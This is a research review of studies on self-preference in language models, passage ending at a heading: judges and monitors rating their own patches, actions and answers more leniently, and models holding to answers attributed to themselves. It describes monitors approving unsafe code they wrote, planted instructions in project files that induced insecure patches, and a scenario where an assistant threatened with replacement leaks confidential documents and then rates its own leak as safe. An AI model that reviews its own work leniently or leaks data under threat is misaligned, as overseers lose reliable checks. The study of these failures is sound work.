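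Recent models still have this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. The quality of their output can't justify that preference. But the models also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and a model that can't pick them out when writing a report may not notice that a person has done so. Its preference could come from poor judgement about research in general rather than from favouring its own reports.

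### Using human ratings to control for quality

Essays and summaries have no answer key. For these, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to estimate how good each text was and then checked whether judges gave their own texts something extra. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which produced 5,364 texts. Three trained raters scored each text on criteria such as helpfulness and completeness, and the same nine models scored them as judges. The researchers fitted an equation that, leaving out an adjustment for each criterion, has this form:

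judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + γ (if the text is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the judge's family) + error

The baseline accounts for a judge's leniency towards all texts, β describes how closely its scores follow human ratings, and γ is its self-bias. In an illustration from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the baseline is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two texts 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the one written by another model and 0.65 to its own.

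GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had negative self-bias, mainly because it rated its own texts harshly on faithfulness to the material in the prompt. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02, so a bias of that size could determine which of them scores higher.

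GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both older Claude models. Similarities in style and content seem a simpler explanation than a judge mistaking a related model's text for its own, and they fit the familiarity account better than the recognition account. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measured quality by the verdicts of three outside models, likewise found that self-preference depended on the style of the responses and on the data used in the later stages of a judge's training.

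These estimates depend on the quality of the human ratings. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement was poor after correcting for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). If the ratings miss some of what makes a strong model's texts good, the equation counts the missing quality as self-bias. A judge will also appear biased towards itself if it rates a certain style more highly than people do and writes in that style. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tried several checks, such as adjusting for length and replacing the human scores with scores from unrelated models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own texts.

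### Disguising the author

If models prefer their own outputs because they recognise them, making those outputs harder to recognise should reduce the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words in the answers with synonyms, and the judge models' preference for their own answers fell. But when Mahbub and Feng tried to remove the differences in style altogether, the preference came back.

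Mahbub and Feng take this to mean that judges can recognise their own answers by more than surface wording. The preference may also have returned for reasons that have little to do with recognition. Once two answers sound alike, a judge can only compare their content, and it is likely to agree with claims and choices it made itself. Disguising the answers is therefore a less dependable remedy than the first result suggests.

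Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a clue to authorship by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 items from the same list of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story, and repeated this 30 times. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple statistical program could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

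The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average than the others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, with 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. It was 0.18 with those two judges included, but the average was not significant when the analysis let the effect differ between judges. The effect also varied widely between judges in that analysis, so an average near zero doesn't mean that every judge was impartial.

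Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity account, because a judge should find its own selections familiar. That inference seems weak because the sentences all came from the same list, and a judge may find them equally predictable whoever picked them. The result fits the recognition account more easily, since the judges may have been unable to recognize their own selections.

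### Adding a label

Chae and colleagues then put authorship into the prompt. For each judge they found 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored almost equally when it didn't know the source. They showed it every selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". They avoided model names because names carry reputations. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the label "Claude" had raised scores and the label "Gemini" had lowered them. The average scores were:

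| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved scores by more than 0.4 points. The true author made almost no difference, as expected given how the researchers matched the pairs. All ten judges gave selections higher scores when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges raised the scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only did the first, and GPT-5.5 only did the second. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, though less under the "own" label.

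GPT-5.5's pattern is hard to call self-preference. The words "another language model" may have triggered a general bias against language models. A third label that credited a person would help settle this.

The effect also depended on what the judge was rating. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the models had written and a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Perhaps a proposal that seems more novel also seems harder to carry out. The label can therefore raise scores on one criterion and lower them on another, which a single score would not show.

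The tests without labels could not have detected this effect. A judge's answer and its rival's always differ in wording, content or correctness, and statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers measure. The label experiment holds the text fixed, but it relies on a sentence stating who wrote the text and on work whose quality is partly subjective. A follow-up question about a coding agent's patch needs no such sentence, and software tests can show whether the patch works.

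## Testing whether a model rates the same action better as its own

Many software teams already let coding agents check their own patches. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact share may be off.

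Khullar and colleagues measured how much a model's verdict on a piece of work changes when it reviews the work in the conversation that produced it instead of in a new one. Models often showed *self-attribution bias*, rating the same item as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own.

### An early test with phishing links

The idea first appeared in a workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025). Its main experiment gave models simulated computer tasks, such as handling an email with a phishing link. The researchers first asked how risky it would be to click the link. They then wrote the click into the model's own turn, as if the model had made it, and asked again. Across 65 high-risk scenarios, the average rating fell from 82 to 61 on a 100-point scale. That is a drop of about 20 points, or a quarter of the original rating, although the abstract describes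 it as "20% less risky".

The models had not decided to click, so the lower ratings must come from how the transcript presented the click. But the two questions differed in timing as well as apparent author, since the first was about a click that might happen and the second was about one that already had. If the transcript shows no harm after the click, a judge might lower its rating for that reason, whoever clicked. A better control would describe the same completed click as another agent's. Khullar and colleagues' later computer-use test has the same difference in timing, because its neutral ratings again concern an action the model has not yet taken.

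### The larger experiment

The 2026 paper added coding and email tasks in which models judged actions they had actually generated. The actions appeared in the user turn of a new conversation (the neutral arrangement), in a previous assistant turn (earlier-turn), or in the same reply as the rating (same-turn). For code patches, all three arrangements used the same scoring guide, which reserved the top two scores for code that should pass every test.

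| Task | What the model judged | Who generated it | What could show the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for real bug reports | The tested models | The projects' own tests |
| Code risk | Patches with a security hole | The tested models | Every patch was unsafe |
| Email | Leaks of confidential documents | The tested models | No separate check |
| Computer use | Actions in 200 situations, half of them involving scam emails | Not the tested models | The researchers' own risk estimates |
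| Essays | Texts about ethical dilemmas | Fixed texts in one test, the models' own stories in another | No separate check |
| Multiple choice | Options in science and ethics questions | The question writers, with the model choosing among them | An answer key, except for 1,000 questions with no valid answer |

Khullar and colleagues say they tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they list eleven, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5.

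### Bad patches and leaked documents

The bug reports came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. Khullar and colleagues kept only problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, because a test of self-review needs many wrong patches.

The main accuracy figures appear to come from GPT-5 rating its own code. The AUROC, which measures how well its ratings separated working patches from failing ones, was 0.99 in the neutral arrangement, 0.92 in the earlier-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. When a working patch was paired with a failing one, GPT-5 ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in the neutral arrangement and 11 times in 100 in the same-turn arrangement, counting each tie as half an error.

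In the code-risk task, instructions planted in the project's files had led the models to write insecure code. Khullar and colleagues discarded the cases where the planted text had no effect, so every remaining patch was unsafe and every approval was a mistake. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared to be its own. A fivefold increase could be from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, so a developer would need the underlying rates to estimate how many unsafe patches would be approved.

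In the email task, the model played a company's assistant that was threatened with replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a neutral prompt, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Such extreme changes were infrequent, but changes towards leniency were five to ten times as common as changes towards harshness.

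Even without bias, random inconsistency would produce more large drops than large rises, because a rating that starts at 9 has far more room to fall than to rise. Noise seems unlikely to explain a change from 10 to 0, but it could account for part of the ratio.

### Its own patches and other models' patches

Khullar and colleagues attribute the bias partly to models somehow recognising their own answers. They tested this by having models rate their own and one another's patches in the neutral and earlier-turn arrangements, then measuring how much the ratings changed between the two. The changes were largest when a model rated its own patches, and many pairs of different models showed little or no change. The bias is therefore unlikely to arise just because the neutral prompt sounds stricter, since that should also have changed how models rated one another's patches.

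A *monitor*, a model that checks an agent's actions for mistakes or harm, could do well on a fixed-item test and then miss problems when it reviews its own work. Khullar and colleagues report that monitors judging their own code had an AUROC of 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement and 0.92 in the earlier-turn arrangement, compared with 0.99 in both when judging another model's code.

Their paper is inconsistent about which models produced these numbers. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor in both cases, but according to the figure's caption, GPT-5 wrote all the patches, and the comparison is between its ratings of them and Claude Sonnet 4's. If the caption is right, only the judge changes, so some of the difference could come from how the two judges respond to follow-up questions about any code. GPT-5's own fall from 0.99 to 0.89 doesn't depend on this comparison. The grid of models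 rating one another covers many more pairs, so it is better evidence that models treat their own patches differently.

According to an appendix, the researchers told the judge when a different model had written the item. If they did this for the grid, the ratings of a model's own patches and of other models' patches would differ in the stated author as well as the true one. This probably matters little, because statements about authorship had only small effects in the same study.

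Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment, asked in an online discussion of the paper whether monitors rate their own actions more leniently than other models' actions. Wu was especially interested in the earlier-turn arrangement because OpenAI's "confessions" use it. Barak, Wu and colleagues describe that method, in which a model reports on its own conduct after completing a task and earns a separate reward for an honest report. One guess in reply was that authorship would make little difference in the neutral arrangement, and Khullar then posted the ratings behind the grid. In those ratings, models showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches in a new conversation but did rate them more leniently in the follow-up arrangement, which Wu took as a straightforward yes.

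Wu also found that almost all the other models scored GPT-5's patches lower than patches by GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. Judges that can tell working code from failing code should normally favour the stronger model's patches. Wu wondered whether the tasks were too easy or the judges were poor. The near-perfect AUROC for GPT-5's patches may therefore not extend to other judges or to patches by other models.

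### What recognition could involve

A patch that an experimenter pastes into the assistant turn may affect a model differently from one the model has just generated. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found such a difference in *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then placed each answer in the assistant turn for all five models. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

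The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and largest for those with about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B did not show this difference before its chat training. After that training, the model could also often report that someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. So when an experimenter pastes text into a model's answer, the model may be able to detect that it didn't write it.

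These experiments did not measure leniency, so they don't show that recognition causes it. Li and colleagues describe an internal signal that could help test whether it does. In models that distinguish their own messages, adding the signal to a user's message made the model claim that message as its own. An experimenter could add the signal to a patch in the user turn while the model rates it. If the rating rose, that would be strong evidence that attribution itself produces leniency.

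However, models recognizing their own text can't explain the computer-use results, because the tested models had generated none of those actions. Their risk ratings still fell when the actions appeared in their own turns. Perhaps a click on a link offers little evidence of who made it, so a model relies on its position in the transcript. A long patch contains more clues that another model wrote it. The difference between a possible click and a completed one may also contribute. Whatever the reason, a fixed-item test can reveal the bias in some tasks and miss it in others.

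### Telling the model who wrote it

Moving a patch from the user turn to an assistant turn changed models' risk ratings much more than stating who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues left insecure patches in the user turn and varied only whether they were attributed to the model itself, a different model, or no one. A model's average risk ratings under these three conditions were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. The ratings fell much further when the model judged a patch it had generated in its own turn.

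A model may have less reason to believe what the user says than to accept the structure of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their results. If it is correct, deleting "your" from a follow-up question might help little while the patch remains in the assistant turn.

The label effect that Chae and colleagues found is similar in size to the one in Khullar and colleagues' study, though the two results seem to conflict. It was about 7% of the scale's range in the first study and 5% in the second, or half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect looks minor in the second study because Khullar and colleagues compared it with a much larger one. But all ten of Chae and colleagues' judges showed the effect, while Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship did not reliably produce leniency. Judging a security hole is also less a matter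 of taste than judging the promise of a story idea.

Telling a model who it is may have a stronger effect than telling it "you wrote this". In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models either their true identity or that they were a different model. The models favoured whichever identity they had been given, including when they evaluated job candidates and security software proposals. This tests whom a model favours after being told its identity, so the result doesn't conflict with a weak effect of "you wrote this".

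### More time to reason

Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget, the number of tokens it can use to think before it answers, in the code-risk task. They found no consistent change in the size of the bias. They also report that the bias persists in reasoning models, but their test of the budget covers only one model and one task.

In Chen and colleagues' tests of self-preference, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. The two findings can both be true, because reasoning may help less when the judge already detects the flaw under a neutral prompt and gives it less weight only when the work appears to be its own.

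The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases. The model may have judged more carefully, or the patch may have seemed less like its own work because the transcripts left out the reasoning that had led to it. The longer that reasoning was, the more of the model's original output was missing. Khullar and colleagues think this second explanation is plausible. To test it, an experimenter could keep the transcript the same and vary only how long the model reasons about the rating.

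### A choice or an anchor

A model may rate an answer higher after choosing it only because the answer now appears in the transcript. This form of anchoring could happen with any answer. Khullar and colleagues designed a multiple-choice test to separate it from a preference for the chosen option. The model rates every option from 0 to 10, chooses one, and rates them all again. The experimenter also fills in each of the other options as the answer, one at a time, to see how much its rating rises.

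Suppose a model first rates options A, B, C and D at 6, 5, 3 and 2. It chooses A and then rates A at 9. When the experimenter fills in B, C or D instead, the rating of the displayed option rises by 1 point. Displaying an option therefore accounts for 1 point of A's 3-point rise, and the other 2 points are specific to the option the model chose. If the ratings of B, C and D had also risen by 3 points, anchoring could explain the whole effect.

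Khullar and colleagues report that models favoured the option they had selected. In the same-turn arrangement of the 2025 version, models rated their chosen option as more correct than before in 65% of questions and less correct in 30%. In the ethics questions, they rated it as less harmful in 70% and more harmful in 22%. The effect was much weaker when the second rating came in a later turn, where 48% of shifts were lenient and 41% harsh. These shares describe only the chosen option, so ruling out anchoring also requires the comparison with the other displayed options.

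That comparison leaves open another explanation. A model usually chooses the option it already considers best, and it might find more support for a good answer when it looks again. The 1,000 unanswerable questions help address this because none of their options is valid. Models still became highly confident in their answers after giving them, and they can't have done so by discovering that the answers were right.

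The neutral condition is also less neutral than in the coding task, because the model chooses an option and rates all of them in a single response, so its choice already appears in its own turn. A comparison with that condition would miss any leniency that comes only from where the choice appears.

### Essays

The abstract of *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* calls the bias "robust across domains", but the longer 2026 paper describes the results for essays and other question-answering tasks as weaker and less consistent. The researchers expected this because the items in these tests were fixed.

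The essay results are also hard to interpret. A table in the 2026 paper ranks ten models from most lenient to most severe towards essays presented as their own. By its labels, only three became more lenient: Claude 3.5 Haiku by 0.74 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.54 and GPT-oss-20b by 0.10. The other seven became harsher, with Gemma 3 27B changing the most, by 2.42 points. On average, the ten models became about half a point harsher.

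But the 2025 version reports that 57% of essay ratings became more lenient in the earlier-turn arrangement and 15% became harsher. Its text puts the lenient share at about a third but still describes the overall effect as leniency. The ranking and these percentages could both be correct if the harsh shifts were rare and very large. Alternatively, the ranking's signs may be reversed. If its numbers are changes in the harmfulness rating, a negative number means that the model found the essay less harmful. Seven of the ten models would then be lenient, in line with the text. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of whether most models are harsher or more lenient on their own essays.

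The arrangement with the strongest effect varies by test. Both versions of the paper describe the effect as strongest in the same-turn arrangement, which produced the lowest AUROC for code correctness. But approvals of unsafe patches increased especially sharply in the earlier-turn arrangement. In the 2025 computer-use test, ratings fell by 20.4 points in the earlier-turn arrangement and by 15.6 in the same-turn one.

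### Longer tasks and later models

All these tasks are short. A model typically produces one patch or takes one action and then rates it. Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions with many steps, or sessions in which software condenses the transcript to save space. After hours of work, an agent's transcript contains many earlier decisions that depend on one another, which might strengthen the bias. It also contains files and tool outputs that the agent did not write, which might weaken the bias.

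The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and no direct replication on later models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests of stated authorship. Chae and colleagues' judges included models from April 2026, and labels still affected their scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of whether Claude models rate transcripts more favourably when told that Claude wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that part of the card, the effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. It was larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. Stated authorship already had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' study, so a small effect in Anthropic's test doesn't show that newer models would judge their own work fairly when asked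 about it in a follow-up question.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) compares reviews in a new session with repeated reviews in the session that produced the work. The new session gave better results, and reviewing twice in the original session was not clearly better than reviewing once. This fits self-attribution bias, but the original session also contains the instructions and the model's earlier reasoning, which could mislead a reviewer whoever appears to have written the work. The two kinds of review also differed in language.

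In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no clear effect in a related test. Models wrote short texts under rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. The researchers kept 85 drafts that broke a rule and found one small edit to each that the program confirmed would fix it. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model judged it in a new conversation. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-point difference could be due to chance, and the test was too small to exclude an effect of up to about 13 points.

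A model could grade its own draft too highly and still accept a specific correction once someone points to the problem. When models rejected a fix to their own draft, almost all of their stated reasons concerned a flaw in the edit, such as a broken rhyme scheme in a limerick. Only 1 of 39 reasons amounted to preferring the original.

The comparison also changed the judge and the conversation at the same time. Authors from all four model families rejected between 14% and 18% of the fixes, while outside judges rejected between 9% and 44%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. Strict outside judges could therefore have hidden a real reluctance among the authors to accept fixes. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other family judge each draft. Having the author judge the same fix again in a new conversation would be more direct, because its own strictness would then apply to both verdicts.

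## Testing whether a model holds to an answer it has given

A model may overrate its own patch and still abandon it at the first objection. In practice, a model often has to judge its own answer while facing an objection to it, as when someone disagrees with a chatbot's answer and the chatbot can either keep or change it. Whether it should change the answer depends on how good the objection is, so a fair test has to set the quality of the objection in advance.

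### The same question, asked twice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model keeps its first answer after seeing advice with a stated accuracy. The model first answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of a named city is 16.8 or 25.3. It then sees the question again, along with advice that the prompt attributes to a second language model but that the researchers write to fit each condition. The prompt says how often the second model is right, from 50% of the time, which it describes as random chance, to 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, contradicts it, or is replaced with "xx".

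The researchers also vary whether the model can see its own first answer. In half of the conditions, the earlier assistant turn reads "My answer is b", and in the other half "xx" replaces the letter. Nobody could run this comparison on people, because they would remember their first answer, but a language model's only record of its answer is the transcript.

The researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters, rather than by asking it. They rescaled these probabilities to match its actual accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time.

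Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after an adjustment for the advice. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, since the model's own earlier answer gave it no new information.

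Some changes to hidden answers are noise. The software picks each answer at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the model can answer the same question differently the second time. But noise can't account for the results under contradicting advice, where Gemma dropped 85.0% of its hidden answers and only 39.2% of its visible ones.

### How far advice should move an answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested which of these rates is closer to correct by comparing the model with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The ideal observer starts from the model's initial confidence and assumes the adviser is as accurate as stated.

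Take a model that is 80% confident in B and hears from a 70% accurate adviser that the answer is A. This can happen in two ways. B may be right and the adviser wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Or A may be right and the adviser right too, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The new confidence in B is the first probability's share of the total:

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

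Confidence should therefore fall from 80% to about 63%, and the model should keep its answer. If the same adviser had agreed, confidence should have risen to about 90%. An ideal observer keeps its answer whenever its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy, and it ignores an adviser who is right half the time.

When the advice agreed with its answer, Gemma 3 12B's confidence moved only about 1.1 times as far as the ideal observer's. When the advice contradicted an answer the model couldn't see, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far. In the example, the model's confidence in B would fall by about 43 points instead of 17, to 37%, which is low enough for it to switch answers. This is only an illustration, because 2.58 is an average over many cases.

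The switching points show the error more directly. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the initial confidence at which Gemma was as likely to abandon a hidden answer as to keep it:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma 3 12B mostly switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma's behavior in the top row is the hardest to justify. The prompt stated that 50% was chance, so the advice was uninformative, but Gemma still usually followed it unless its confidence was above 77%.

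Kumaran and colleagues raise the possibility that training that rewards models for pleasing people may have made them too deferential. But they point out that simple sycophancy should also make a model overrate advice that agrees with it, which Gemma barely did. The ideal figures are approximate because the formula assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently, but according to the prompt, both had trained on the same data.

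### Stubborn and easily talked round

The two biases have opposite effects on confidence, and in Gemma 3 12B they nearly cancelled. When the advice contradicted a hidden answer, the model ended up 0.30 less confident in that answer than the ideal observer. When the answer was visible, it ended up 0.09 more confident. It still overreacted to the contradiction by a factor of about 2, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence enough to offset this. A developer who tested only visible answers with contradicting advice would think the model's confidence was about right, and would miss that it was 0.21 too confident when it received no advice.

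GPT-4o did not show the same balance. On a harder set of latitude questions with the advice blanked out, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. Advice that contradicted its answer nearly eliminated this difference, and the model then changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones.

Gemma 3 27B behaved much like the smaller Gemma model. In a smaller test of 150 questions per condition, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 42.6% of hidden answers and 18.1% of visible ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed. It evidently wasn't using the advice, so the test couldn't measure its biases.

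All of these models are now old. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested a newer one, Qwen3.5-27B, on multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. Without advice, it got about 1% of them wrong. A short note naming a wrong option raised this to 10.9% when the note was in the system message and 21.7% when it came after the options, just before the model answered. Adding a persuasive false argument raised the error rate to 67.2% when the argument came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. The notes included no accuracy figure, so the model can't be compared with an ideal observer, but few readers would want a model to abandon such secure answers because of an anonymous argument.

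Some models hold to their answers much more firmly than others. Ni cites a test in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Only testing a current model can therefore show whether it overreacts to criticism, as the models Kumaran and colleagues studied in 2025 did.

### Could the model be copying?

A model that sticks to a visible answer might be repeating the letter without reading the question again. Kumaran and colleagues checked this by asking Gemma to choose the even number from a pair, a task it always gets right. In some trials, they put the wrong answer in Gemma's earlier turn. Gemma changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers 8.8% of the time, so it was reading the question.

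That rules out pure copying. But in about a quarter of the trials, the model kept an answer it could easily have seen was wrong. The average covers all kinds of advice, some of which may have supported the wrong answer.

Text in the prompt might also outweigh what a model learned in training. The first answer is in the prompt, while the latitudes of real cities are stored in the model's weights. To put both in the prompt, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes there. Gemma changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden. The bias was about its original size according to the paper's main text, but significantly smaller according to a figure caption. In either case, it clearly didn't depend on where the knowledge came from.

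A model may also repeat an answer just because it would reach the same answer again. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' direct answers with their step-by-step reasoning on the same questions and found that the longer reasoning often reproduced the initial mistake. In a related test, Qwen3-8B chose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final one. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, it preferred the final answer 97.7% of the time and never picked the earlier answer when only that one was right. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence of attachment. The comparison with hidden answers addresses this problem, because a model that would reach the same answer anyway should do so in both conditions.

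Researchers can also look for the effect inside open models. In Armstrong's experiments, a Yes or No in the model's earlier turn shifted its answer to a different question. Armstrong compared the internal activity that followed each word in 22 models and found that much of the useful difference lay along a single direction, shared across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the shift, while removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%.

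A specific internal signal carries the earlier answer forward. But Armstrong didn't attribute the first answer to anyone else, so the signal may record only that the answer was Yes, not who gave it.

### When the first answer belongs to another model

The bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude test but told Gemma that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

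They conclude that the model sticks specifically to its own answer, and compare this to Henkel and Mather's finding that people remember more favourably the option they believe they chose. They suggest that the model has a drive for self-consistency and treats its earlier choice as a stand-in for the evidence behind it.

The supplementary prompt changes more than the author of the first answer, so its result calls for caution. It adds that the first model's accuracy "is unknown", right before giving the adviser's accuracy. It also invites Gemma to change "the original answer of LLM 1", where the main prompt invited it to change its own. Gemma may have treated this as a choice between two advisers, only one of which had a known accuracy. Ignoring the other would then be reasonable, and the result would be weak evidence about self-consistency. But Gemma readily followed advisers that were no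 better than chance, so the missing accuracy may not fully explain why the visible answer had no effect. A cleaner test would describe the other model as equally accurate and leave the rest of the wording unchanged.

### Telling a model what it chose

In other experiments, researchers tell the model that it made a choice, but no earlier turn contains that choice. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted Henkel and Mather's memory experiment. Seventeen models chose between pairs of options and then had to say which option each feature had belonged to. Although the models could have looked up the features earlier in the conversation, most matched good features more accurately to the options they had chosen than to those they had rejected. GPT models also tended to attribute bad features to their chosen options, which looks more like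 a habit of naming the chosen option than like favouritism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

The main test does not rely on memory. One agent picks between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. A second agent is told which candidate "was chosen" and comments on the neutral traits. GPT-4o then scores the comments from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most of the 19 models commented more favourably on the chosen candidate.

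The researchers then changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you":

| | Chosen candidate | Rejected candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 | 5.8 |
| 284 people judging their own choices | 2.11 | −2.17 | 4.3 |

Zhuang and colleagues describe the added words as increasing the model's perceived control, but the words state who chose, not who controls the outcome. About two thirds of the final gap was present before the prompt named any chooser. That part could arise because learning that somebody picked a candidate is some reason to think well of that candidate, or because a request to comment on a decision can sound like a request to defend it. Only the remaining third could be due to ownership, and even that is uncertain because the study had no "chosen by another model" condition to show whether naming any chooser would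 have had the same effect.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, included the missing comparison between answers attributed to the model and answers attributed to others. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale between two courses of action, and recorded which position each model favoured. They then presented each dilemma again with a line claiming that the model itself, the user, or another AI had previously chosen a different position. This claim was always false. They counted a model as committed if it now gave the claimed position a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

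| Model | Planted position called the model's own | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4o followed an answer attributed to the user less than half as often as one attributed to itself, so flattering the user can't explain its result. The effect was much smaller in the other five models. When the line recalled the model's own previous answer, they committed between 12% (GPT-5.4) and 42% (Qwen-3.7-Max) of the time. The gap between "own" and "another AI" was 5 to 27 points, in the same direction in all five.

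Wang and Koch attribute the effect to the word "your". They tested lines such as "Note that your previous answer was 6" with and without "your" and with and without "Note that". For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough to produce the effect. But GPT-4o committed 80.6% of the time with both, 24.2% with only "your", 13.3% with only "Note that", and 10.8% with neither. The words seem to work together in GPT-4o, perhaps because the full line reads like an instruction to stay consistent.

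A follow-up added an argument for the model's original position. Seven of the models kept between 26% and 47% of their commitments to the planted position, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. In the models with enough cases to compare, it made no difference whose view the planted position was said to be. Each follow-up was a fresh request that restated the planted position next to the counterargument, so the model had no earlier reply of its own to defend.

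Disagreement also affected GPT-4o less on moral questions than on latitudes. In another of their experiments, three copies of the same model argued for positions assigned by the researchers. When one copy supported GPT-4o's first answer and two opposed it, the probability that GPT-4o gave to its answer rose by 0.27. It fell, by 0.15, only when all three opposed it, whereas a single contradiction had usually been enough in the latitude test. The difference may arise because moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so an adviser cannot be 70% accurate about them.

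### Why stated authorship matters in some tests and hardly in others

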